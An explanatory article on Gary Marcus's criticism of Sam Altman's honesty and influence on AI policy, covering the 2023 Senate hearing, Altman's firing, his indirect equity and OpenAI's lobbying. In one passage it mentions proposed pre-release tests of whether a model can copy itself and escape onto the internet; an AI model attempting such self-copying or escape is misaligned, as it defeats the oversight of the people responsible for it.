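# Gary Marcus's criticism of Sam Altman's honesty and influence over AI policy

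## The May 2023 Senate hearing where Marcus and Altman testified together

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the artificial intelligence industry. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Marcus argues that Altman lacks candor, meaning that he fails to tell people what they need to know even when he says nothing false, and that governments should not let him steer AI policy. Marcus did not yet hold that view when the two men testified side by side before a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. They agreed on much of what Congress should do, and Marcus made a point of telling the senators that Altman was sincere.

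Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. He became known academically for research on how people acquire language, then wrote bestselling books and founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought. In AI he is known mostly as a skeptic of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's chatbots. According to the forum notes *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, he thought at the time that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that it was also dangerous because chatbots invent facts, give bad advice and can produce misinformation cheaply. TechCrunch wrote that week that he was becoming more prominent, thanks to a newsletter, a podcast and his unease about unchecked AI.

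Altman ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and cofounded OpenAI in 2015. The company's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. By 2023 the nonprofit controlled a commercial arm, which sold ChatGPT subscriptions and charged developers for access to its models. This arm had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft and capped the returns that investors could earn. The structure was unusual for a technology company, and it helped Altman in Washington. Senator Cory Booker called him "a bit of a unicorn" and invited him to explain to the public why OpenAI was a nonprofit.

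The hearing came six months after ChatGPT's launch. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, opened it by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Marcus, Altman, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified under oath for more than three hours. Much of the senators' goodwill came from regret over social media, which they felt Congress had failed to regulate in time. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Dick Durbin says he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them." Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* was a little cooler, calling Altman's request a smart maneuver because a company that expects regulation anyway benefits from welcoming it and helping to shape it.

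### What each man asked for

Marcus and Altman stated their proposals most clearly when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would impose if they were "queen or king for a day."

Altman wanted a new agency that would license developers to build or release AI models above a certain level of capability, and that could revoke those licenses. He also asked for safety standards consisting of specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the open internet. Lastly, he wanted experts from outside both the company and the agency to audit whether models meet those standards.

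Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug approval process. When a company puts a product in front of 100 million people, he told Kennedy, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." He also wanted a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and public funding for research on making AI trustworthy instead of just bigger. When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him on how a license would work, he said that the developer should have to make a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough to release. Scientifically qualified reviewers from outside the company would then judge whether the developer had addressed the risks.

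These lists overlap considerably, and the overlap drew the attention that day. Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* (2023) made their shared support for a new federal agency its headline. Montgomery dissented, telling Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed and preferred rules for particular high-risk uses. When Marcus proposed an international body for AI, Altman asked to speak in support and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedent. Both men endorsed labels that would tell users how accurate a model is. In *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), his written answers to the committee that June, Marcus also agreed with Altman that the law needed a new liability framework.

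The two men were further apart than this suggests, because they meant different things by "licensing." Altman wanted it to depend on what a model can do. He told Hirono that the scheme was meant for the approach to AGI, not for "what these models are capable of today." When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law might draw the line, Altman said that a threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easiest, but that he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. In his written answers in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he confined licensing to "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models" and listed open questions about how to define them. He also saw a role for voluntary commitments by the companies while governments worked on the rules.

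Marcus wanted regulation to depend on how many people a product reaches. In his written answers, he proposed that every large-scale deployment go through something like a clinical trial, in which outside experts could demand more data and further safeguards, while small research releases would need little more than registration. He also proposed requiring all deployed generative AI systems to be licensed and watermarked so that harms could be traced to their source. These rules would have applied immediately to a product with ChatGPT's reach, whereas Altman said his scheme would not have required licenses for the models then on the market. No senator or witness pointed out this difference at the hearing.

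They did disagree openly about a pause. That spring, Marcus had signed a public letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he stood by it, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally." He was content for research to continue, but wanted to halt deployment at the scale of 100 million people until developers had good safety cases. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush version of the proceedings, also includes Altman's reply. Altman thought the letter had the wrong frame because what mattered was audits, adversarial testing and standards, "not a calendar clock pause." He said OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it and was not then training a GPT-5. When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation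 must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025).

### Marcus's distrust of the companies

In his opening statement, Marcus said, "The Big Tech companies' preferred plan boils down to 'Trust us,'" and asked why anyone should with so much money at stake. He warned that "missions drift" and gave OpenAI as his example. It had set out to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," but seven years later, he said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft and caught up in a search engine battle that had also pushed Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out products. TIME ran the statement under the headline *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech* (2023).

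Marcus made the charge more specific in his prepared testimony to the committee. OpenAI had endorsed independent audits before the release of new systems, but Marcus wrote that it had not submitted to them. Altman, however, told the senators in his opening statement that before any release OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits." Whether the two accounts conflict depends largely on what counts as an audit. Altman's written answers describe outside specialists who probe a model for particular risks, a safety board that reviews the most novel models, and a published "system card" in which OpenAI reports the results. This process does involve outsiders, but OpenAI decides what to test, when the risk is low enough and whether to release. Marcus wanted examiners who could insist on seeing more and hold back a release, and by that stricter definition his complaint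 was fair.

Marcus was just as uneasy that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data had gone into GPT-4. "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not," he told Hawley. Without that knowledge, he said, outsiders could not work out which way the model might nudge its users' opinions. He warned Booker of a technocracy combined with oligarchy, in which a few firms shape what people believe. Throughout the hearing, he proposed involving independent scientists, working with government, both before and after products reached the public.

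Senator Peter Welch asked what perils a new agency might bring. Altman answered first that rules might slow the United States down and let China pull ahead, or burden small firms with costs that only a company like OpenAI could afford. Marcus then raised regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the regulator meant to oversee them, or of the rules it writes. He had in mind rules that resemble greenwashing, where "nothing really happens" except that the burden keeps smaller competitors out.

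Altman had just described half of the danger Marcus warned about, and Marcus added, "I fully agree with everything that Mr. Altman said." The record doesn't support reading Marcus's warning as an attack on Altman, despite what Marcus wrote later. Hawley pushed the point harder than either of them. He said that the interests agencies regulate usually end up controlling them, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let injured people sue. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits but thought them too slow to be the main tool, since a case can take a decade or more.

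### The worst fear, the money and the sincerity

Three short exchanges from the hearing have had a longer life than the proposals.

The first exchange began when Blumenthal read out an old statement by Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman for his. Altman answered about jobs. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature," that it would automate some work entirely, and that he was optimistic about future jobs. Marcus, who spoke after Montgomery, gave his own view of employment and put AGI perhaps 50 years away. He then said he was not sure he was allowed to comment on Altman's answer, but he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear. "And he never told us what his worst fear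 actually is," he said, adding that it was relevant to find out.

Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the field and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world," which could happen in many different ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. He conceded the scale of the danger without saying what it was, and he did not mention extinction, though Blumenthal had come close to using the word himself. Altman became more specific later that morning, mentioning self-copying models to Kennedy and biological agents to Ossoff. Still, Marcus had caught him answering an easier question than the one he had been asked. Marcus was politely complaining about Altman's candor, saying he had left out what his listeners most needed to hear, before he had any quarrel with Altman's character.

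After Altman listed his three reforms, Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer them. "I love my current job," Altman said, and the room laughed. Kennedy then said, almost in passing, that he supposed Altman made a lot of money. "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance," Altman replied. "I have no equity in OpenAI." Surprised, Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. "I'm doing this because I love it," Altman said.

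The answer helped Altman because he had just asked Congress to set up an agency that would license his own company and its competitors. Such a request from an owner invites suspicion of self-interest, but a chief executive with no shares, whose company answers to a nonprofit, seems to have much less to gain. No one followed up by asking whether he held an interest in some other way. Marcus later came to see the reply as misleading, and it is central to his charge that Altman is not candid.

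Marcus remarked on Altman's sincerity late in the hearing, during Blumenthal's second round of questions. Altman had said that senators should also spend time on the risks of more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal mentioned that he and Altman had talked privately. "You know how much I care," Altman said, and Blumenthal agreed. Marcus then asked to add something for the record. He said that he was sitting closer to Altman than he ever had, except once before, and that Altman's "sincerity in talking about those fears is very apparent physically," in a way that did not come across on television. Altman thanked him.

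Several people in the room felt the same. Booker said he believed in Altman's values from their conversations, and Blumenthal closed by calling the witnesses' willingness to take part "genuine and authentic." Marcus's endorsement counted for more because he was there as the skeptic and had spent the morning telling senators not to take companies at their word. But it was weak evidence, since he was judging Altman's manner while sitting next to him, and he vouched only that Altman really was afraid of what AI might do. A person can honestly hold that fear and still be less than forthcoming about his finances or his company's conduct, so nothing Marcus said that day contradicts his later charges outright.

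Marcus's later criticism of Altman was a reversal, though he already distrusted AI companies at the time of the hearing. He told Senator Booker that the shape of his life had changed that February, when Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney and left it on the market after it advised a journalist to get divorced. Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica had also run into trouble, but their makers had pulled them. After Sydney, Marcus wrote less about technical questions and turned to policy. He told the senators that good intentions at a company like OpenAI offered little protection, and he worried about whoever might come after Altman rather than about Altman himself. "Sam's values I think have come clear today," he said, but "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them."

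## Marcus's charge that Altman is not candid

On November 17, 2023, six months after the hearing, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors decided to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. They gave no examples. Investors pressed for Altman's return, some 750 employees backed him, and within five days he was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Altman returned without a seat on it. OpenAI promised that an independent committee of the new board would oversee a review of what had happened.

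Most commentators sided with Altman, but Marcus said the prospect of a quick reversal made him feel "sick to his stomach," as Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman*. His argument that weekend was more about power than honesty. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had no financial interest in the company and were supposed to look out for humanity, and people with money at stake were about to overturn their decision. "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog," he wrote. Altman himself had told Bloomberg that summer that "no one person should be trusted here" and that the board's power to fire him was important. Marcus said the reversal might imperil OpenAI's mission "if there was any substance at all" to the directors' concerns, but he did not yet claim that they had good grounds.

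### The case in "Not consistently candid"

In a December post called "Not consistently candid," Marcus rejected the explanations then circulating for Altman's firing. A popular theory on X was that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest because Quora had its own chatbot. The journalist Kara Swisher described a palace coup by a hopeless board over a difference of opinion. Mike Solana, a technology writer, suggested in effect that Toner was a communist. Marcus objected that none of these theories allowed for the board having a legitimate point. He preferred what he called "a really dopey one," that the directors had fired Altman for the reason they gave.

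Marcus admitted that there was little evidence for this explanation at first. Swisher had half persuaded him otherwise for a while, and the main evidence for it was a post on X by Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher who said Altman had lied to him. Marcus initially took the post for hearsay. Then Emily Chang, a Bloomberg journalist, reported that talks over Altman's return had stalled because he wanted a statement absolving him of wrongdoing. Marcus wrote that this might be standard practice, but it caught his attention.

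He also read the settlement as evidence against Altman. D'Angelo kept his board seat, and Altman defended him on X afterwards. Altman gave up his own seat, accepted that his ally Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lose his too, and agreed to an internal investigation. Marcus doubted that Altman would have conceded so much if there had been nothing against him.

This inference is weak. An innocent executive who wanted his company back quickly might have accepted the same terms, and might even have welcomed an investigation. The fact that D'Angelo stayed on the board does count against the theory that he had acted out of self-interest, but it does not show that Altman misled him. Marcus had stronger evidence in a New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, which gave the first inside account of the directors' thinking since their statement. Marcus wrote that the article fitted the dull explanation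 that the board had said what it meant.

### The equity answer

Marcus was at the witness table when Altman told Senator Kennedy, under oath, that he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus later wrote that this was "only half the truth," because he had discovered that Altman had an indirect stake. Altman owned a stake in Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he used to run, and Y Combinator owned a stake in OpenAI. Marcus argued that Altman surely knew this, having led both organizations, and should have told the senators.

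Altman's statement, "I have no equity in OpenAI," was accurate in the ordinary sense of the words but incomplete. Someone who owns part of a fund does not personally hold the fund's shares. Kennedy was asking about money, though, and the reply gave the impression that Altman gained nothing from OpenAI's growth. Altman could have corrected that impression with one more sentence. His answer was not candid enough, and how serious that is depends on whether he was hiding the stake and how much it was worth.

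The evidence that Altman hid his financial interest in OpenAI is weak. On June 22, 2023, about five weeks after the hearing, Fortune (2023) reported that he held no stake in OpenAI and stood to gain only an "immaterial" fraction of his initial investment through Y Combinator. The interest was public more than five months before Marcus wrote about it. Altman also told a conference audience that he had wondered about taking a single share "so I never have to answer this question again." That is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive Congress, though it also shows that he knew people cared about the question.

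There are only descriptions and guesses of the stake's value. OpenAI called it a "small investment." Marcus guessed that it "may well be worth tens of millions of dollars," and in a footnote raised this to many tens of millions, possibly more, at OpenAI's new valuation of $86 billion. He cited no documents for either estimate and called on Altman and OpenAI to disclose the actual value. The two descriptions are compatible, since a stake worth $50 million would have been about 0.06 percent of an $86 billion company but more than most people earn in a lifetime.

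Altman's holding has changed little in form since then. The board discussed granting him equity in 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that he and OpenAI's chief financial officer said his lack of a stake worried investors. He still has no direct stake. He confirmed the indirect one in court in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He was testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder who accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. Dina's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (2026) summarizes an interview published that October, in which Altman spoke of a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure." He also said that turning down stock had been a mistake, because people found the choice so strange that it destroyed trust.

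The day before Marcus's post, WIRED reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a startup in which Altman had a stake. Marcus wrote that if Altman was already working on the deal at the time of the hearing, he should have disclosed that too. The non-binding agreement dated from 2019, before the hearing. But Kennedy had not asked about suppliers, and the exchange lasted a few seconds, so it is a stretch to fault Altman for not mentioning Rain.

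Rain was a small part of Altman's holdings. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) described a document from the Musk trial that listed more than $2 billion of his holdings in companies that had done business with OpenAI. Musk and several state attorneys general accused him of self-dealing, and Congress was investigating. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If so, he met his duty to OpenAI, but the senators in 2023 had no such disclosure. They could not tell from his answer of "no equity" that he could still profit when OpenAI bought from firms he partly owned. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about the Senate answer in cross-examination and, like Marcus, complained that he had left out the indirect interest.

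The OpenAI Startup Fund raises a different problem, because Altman's own directors were uninformed. The fund invested in young AI companies under OpenAI's name, but Altman legally owned it. Toner later said that he had not told the board this, and a reader repeated her complaint in the comments on Marcus's newsletter. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, had always meant this to be temporary, and had given him no financial interest in it. It then transferred control to someone else. Even if Altman had no financial interest in the fund, the board lacked a basic fact about the man it supervised.

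### What directors and colleagues allege

The law firm WilmerHale finished the promised review in March 2024, after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released, the firm concluded that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales." This supports Marcus's dull explanation, because it means that the directors did act on a loss of trust, but it is not a finding that Altman lied to them. The firm also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not driven the decision, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The new board expressed full confidence in him and returned him to the board.

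WilmerHale faulted the old board for firing Altman without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. *OpenAI #10*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes Altman's own recollection that the directors fired him by surprise on a video call and published their post right after hanging up.

OpenAI did not publish the report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot tell which incidents the lawyers examined or what they concluded about them. Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

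Toner became more specific in a podcast interview that May. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board after she cowrote a paper that portrayed the safety approach of OpenAI's rival Anthropic more favorably than OpenAI's. She was in a position to know what Altman had told her fellow directors, but she also had a grievance, having lost her seat in the fight. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, told the podcast he was disappointed that she was revisiting the matter and pointed to the review.

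Two books published in May 2025, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, reconstructed Altman's firing from interviews with insiders. Both traced it largely to evidence that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had brought to the outside directors. The complaints thus came from two of Altman's most senior colleagues, though his defenders had tended to portray the board as remote from the company. Altman cooperated with Hagey but not with Hao. He said before publication that no book would get everything right and that some people were intent on twisting things.

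The most serious allegations concern safety reviews, where directors and executives needed accurate information to do their jobs. In a sworn deposition for the Musk trial, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department did not think a new model needed to go before the company's deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No," Peters reports in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied*. The India episode concerns an omission rather than a false statement. Altman briefed the board for hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. McCauley learned of it when an employee pulled her aside as she left the meeting.

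The India story appears in an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the New Yorker in April 2026. They spoke with more than a hundred people, interviewed Altman repeatedly, and drew on the memos behind the firing. Sutskever had assembled about seventy pages of workplace messages for the board. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and cofounded Anthropic, had kept his own notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the reporters as describing "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations."

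Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* goes through the article's main episodes. In one, Amodei discovered that a clause in a deal with Microsoft let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with other companies, which undercut a safety commitment Altman had agreed to protect. Altman denied that the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman does not remember this. In another, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to a team studying how to control very advanced AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team put the real share at one to two percent. The researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. In a third, from 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. He promised one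 official evidence but never sent it. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

On WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that he and Farrow had found no single conclusive piece of evidence, only small incidents that added up. In one of the trivial ones, colleagues thought Altman had claimed to be a table tennis champion, then saw him play badly. Altman says it was probably a joke. Farrow thought the harshest critics went too far. He saw Altman less as a schemer than as a people pleaser who tells each listener what that person wants to hear and has begun to reckon with the consequences.

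The article calls for some caution because many of its sources are anonymous, as NonZero Newsletter pointed out, and several of the named ones are Altman's competitors. Farrow also described rivals, including intermediaries for Musk, pushing damaging claims about Altman's private life, for which he and Marantz found no evidence. Mowshowitz thought the piece mostly fair but said it belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. In the article's favor, the memos date from the time of the events, and people who disliked one another reached similar judgments independently; Amodei and Sutskever, for example, were never close.

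A few days after the New Yorker article was published, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and he answered the article in a blog post. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reproduced part of the post. Altman called the article "incendiary," but he also wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse, which had caused "great pain for me and OpenAI," or of handling himself badly in the conflict with the old board. He did not concede that he had deceived anyone. Still, his avoidance of conflict could plausibly explain the behavior his colleagues describe, since a person who dislikes confrontation may give two people incompatible assurances without meaning to cheat either.

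Marcus took the investigation as vindication, writing in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that it made the case against trusting Altman "significantly more strongly." He was right, but the new evidence has little to do with his equity charge. It comes mostly from people who worked with Altman and say he misled them in person, whereas in 2023 Marcus was reasoning from the terms of a settlement and one answer at a hearing.

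### The Musk trial

Some of these people testified under oath at the trial a few weeks later. Toner said that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that his 2023 memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He had changed sides during the crisis and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Fortune (2026) reported his explanation that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. That reason has no bearing on whether the memo was true, although many people took his signature as a sign that the charges were empty.

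Molo also produced a 2017 message in which Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they did not trust his judgments during negotiations over OpenAI's future. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Brockman nonetheless remained Altman's closest ally and was his codefendant in Oakland.

Altman rejected the accusations in court, where he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person," KEYT reported. He said that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board." He would not agree that the directors had fired him for lying, and attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The dispute is therefore partly about intent, which is hard for outsiders to prove. A Bloomberg Law column, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), said after two weeks of testimony that no smoking-gun document had appeared.

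Musk had his own interests in the case. He ran a competing AI company and sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described Musk's lawyers using the earlier testimony, along with older criticism from Altman's career, to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified in turn that in 2017 Musk had demanded control of a planned for-profit arm, said he would want it only at first, and refused to sign anything to that effect. According to Altman, when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children.

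The evidence favors Altman's version of his break with Musk. Mowshowitz, who says that Altman "lies quite a lot," compared the New Yorker's account of the break with both men's versions and concluded that Altman's was "the more accurate one." That judgment carries weight because it comes from a severe critic. It also limits the charge that Altman is not candid. His record is a reason to check what he says, but in this case the check supported his version of events.

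## Marcus's case against letting Altman shape AI policy

Marcus wrote *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) on the second anniversary of the Senate hearing, and in it he asked whether Altman had meant any of what he told the senators. "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have," he wrote. In 2023 Altman had asked Congress to create a licensing agency. According to Marcus, OpenAI was already lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and by May 2025 Altman was back in the Senate "effectively trying to block AI regulation at every turn." The documents support much of this account, but not all of it.

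### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on AI it classes as "high risk." In 2022 European legislators were debating whether to include general-purpose systems, which can do many jobs, in that class. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed, from documents TIME obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI argued against including them. Three OpenAI employees raised the issue with Commission officials in Brussels that June, and in September the company sent EU officials a seven-page white paper.

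In the paper, OpenAI supported the Act as a whole but asked for narrower rules and supplied replacement wording. It wanted an exemption for any provider that banned high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. It opposed an amendment that would have made a system high risk if its text could pass for a person's, and said labeling rules would be enough. It also asked to make safety updates without a new official assessment each time. It wanted to keep tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions out of the high-risk class, though it agreed that software used to decide who gets hired belonged there.

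OpenAI got much of this. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights told TIME. It is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result, because Microsoft, Google and the US government had lobbied for similar changes. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reports that the US government warned in October 2022 that the Act's risk-management duties would be very burdensome for makers of general-purpose models and sometimes impossible to meet.

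Marcus wrote that the lobbying went on "even as Altman was telling Congress that he supported AI regulation." Most of what TIME documented happened in 2022, well before the hearing. The latest meeting it described, in March 2023, was a demonstration of ChatGPT's safety features. Altman's own words are better evidence that the lobbying and the testimony overlapped. In May 2023, the month of the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he later took this back.

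OpenAI's positions in Washington and Brussels appeared consistent. Altman wanted licenses for future models, and his company opposed strict duties for GPT-3, which it was already selling. This combination suited OpenAI, because the rules Altman welcomed would apply later, while the ones it opposed would have cost it money much sooner. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety practices but resisted making them a legal minimum. His criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI's wording would have made misuse checks a condition of the exemption. Still, the senators who praised Altman for inviting regulation did not know what his company had asked for in Europe, because TIME published its story five weeks after the hearing.

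### Altman's return to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, at a hearing on how the United States could win the AI race. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), was mostly about the promise of AGI, how people were using ChatGPT and the advances he expected. It included a call for more infrastructure near the end but no request for regulation. At the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

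Tech Policy Press, Hendrix's publication, summarized this as Altman rejecting any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked more narrowly about government approval. Altman told another senator that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's own process.

Even on the narrower reading, Altman had changed his position. A license to release a model is a form of prior approval, and it was the first thing he asked for in 2023. Given the word "heavy-handed", he could say that he had wanted a lighter version. But he had reserved licensing for systems approaching AGI, and in his 2025 statement he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. By his own account, the time for licensing was getting close, but he had stopped asking for it.

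But "at every turn" is an exaggeration. Altman agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should be based on risk. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, he said, "No, I think some policy is good." He supported a single federal framework instead of 50 state ones, and he agreed that the law should protect people from deepfakes. In the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, he asks for a "reasonable, fair, light touch regulatory framework."

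These statements committed Altman to very little. He was the only one of the four witnesses to say that the country did not need its standards institute, NIST, to set AI standards, though he added that it could help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thought that Altman's phrase "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" amounted to no regulation. A fairer summary than Marcus's is that Altman endorsed regulation in general but opposed the kinds that could delay a release.

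Marcus made a similar complaint about copyright. Altman had said in 2023 that content creators needed to benefit from AI, but OpenAI had since pushed for free training material. Altman's 2025 testimony supports this complaint too, since he told Cruz that "things can fall apart" if American rules on training data were not competitive with those elsewhere.

Marcus explained the change by saying that Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room" and tells people what they want to hear. Altman said he had learned more about how the world works and had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He gave the example of Europe, where lengthy approval processes meant that users got new features late. Altman's testimony fits both explanations. An honest person could change his mind for the reason he gave, but his audience had also changed. The senators of 2023 had welcomed regulation, while Cruz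 opened the 2025 hearing by attacking European rules.

### OpenAI's positions in 2026

Since then OpenAI has moved back toward government oversight. In June 2026 it limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the White House's request, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). In July Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set safety standards and give countries and companies that followed them access to AI (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Marcus had been calling for an international body since before the 2023 hearing, though not for one led by a single country.

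In September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, the first model that it rated "critical" for its hacking ability. The Trump administration had set up a voluntary review that could give officials up to 30 days with a model before its release. Altman called the review a "productive process," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A week later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and said that OpenAI would support state legislation until Congress acted. On September 29 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

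Marcus's 2025 claim that Altman "is actively resisting" regulation therefore no longer describes OpenAI's stated policy. Lehane's proposal is close to what Altman asked for in 2023, because it is mandatory and depends on what a model can do. Altman's defenders can say that he always wanted rules for very capable models and that such models have now arrived. Marcus could answer that the White House had begun asking for reviews and that Altman was again adjusting to the political mood. A vote on a bill that could delay one of OpenAI's releases would be a better test than any of these statements, since the company can leave a voluntary arrangement when it becomes burdensome.

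### *Taming Silicon Valley*

Marcus set out his wider case in *Taming Silicon Valley* (MIT Press, September 2024). Altman is one of its several targets. Fortune published a chapter under the title *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), in which Marcus describes how technology companies win over the public and governments.

Marcus argues that AI companies promise far more than they can deliver, that few journalists hold them to it, and that investors fund them on the strength of those promises. The prospect of huge profits then gives the companies political power, because governments are reluctant to interfere with a possible source of wealth. Executives warn that China will get ahead and that AI might kill everyone. Marcus thinks the second warning makes their products sound more powerful and draws attention away from present harms they have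 no solution for, such as misinformation and voice-cloning scams. Executives also play down those harms. Marcus quotes Microsoft's chief economist, who said in 2023 that regulators should wait until there was "at least a little bit of harm," and compares such arguments to the tobacco industry's.

Marcus uses Altman to illustrate several of these methods. OpenAI said that its board would determine when AGI had been achieved, and Marcus thinks this was a clever way to imply that AGI was near and that OpenAI would get there first. He also retells the story of the equity answer, but grants that Altman probably works mostly for love of the job, "and the power that goes with it." In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview about the book, he asked why Altman was among the most powerful people on the planet when OpenAI had never made a profit. He answered that governments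 and the media were giving Altman power based on a promise.

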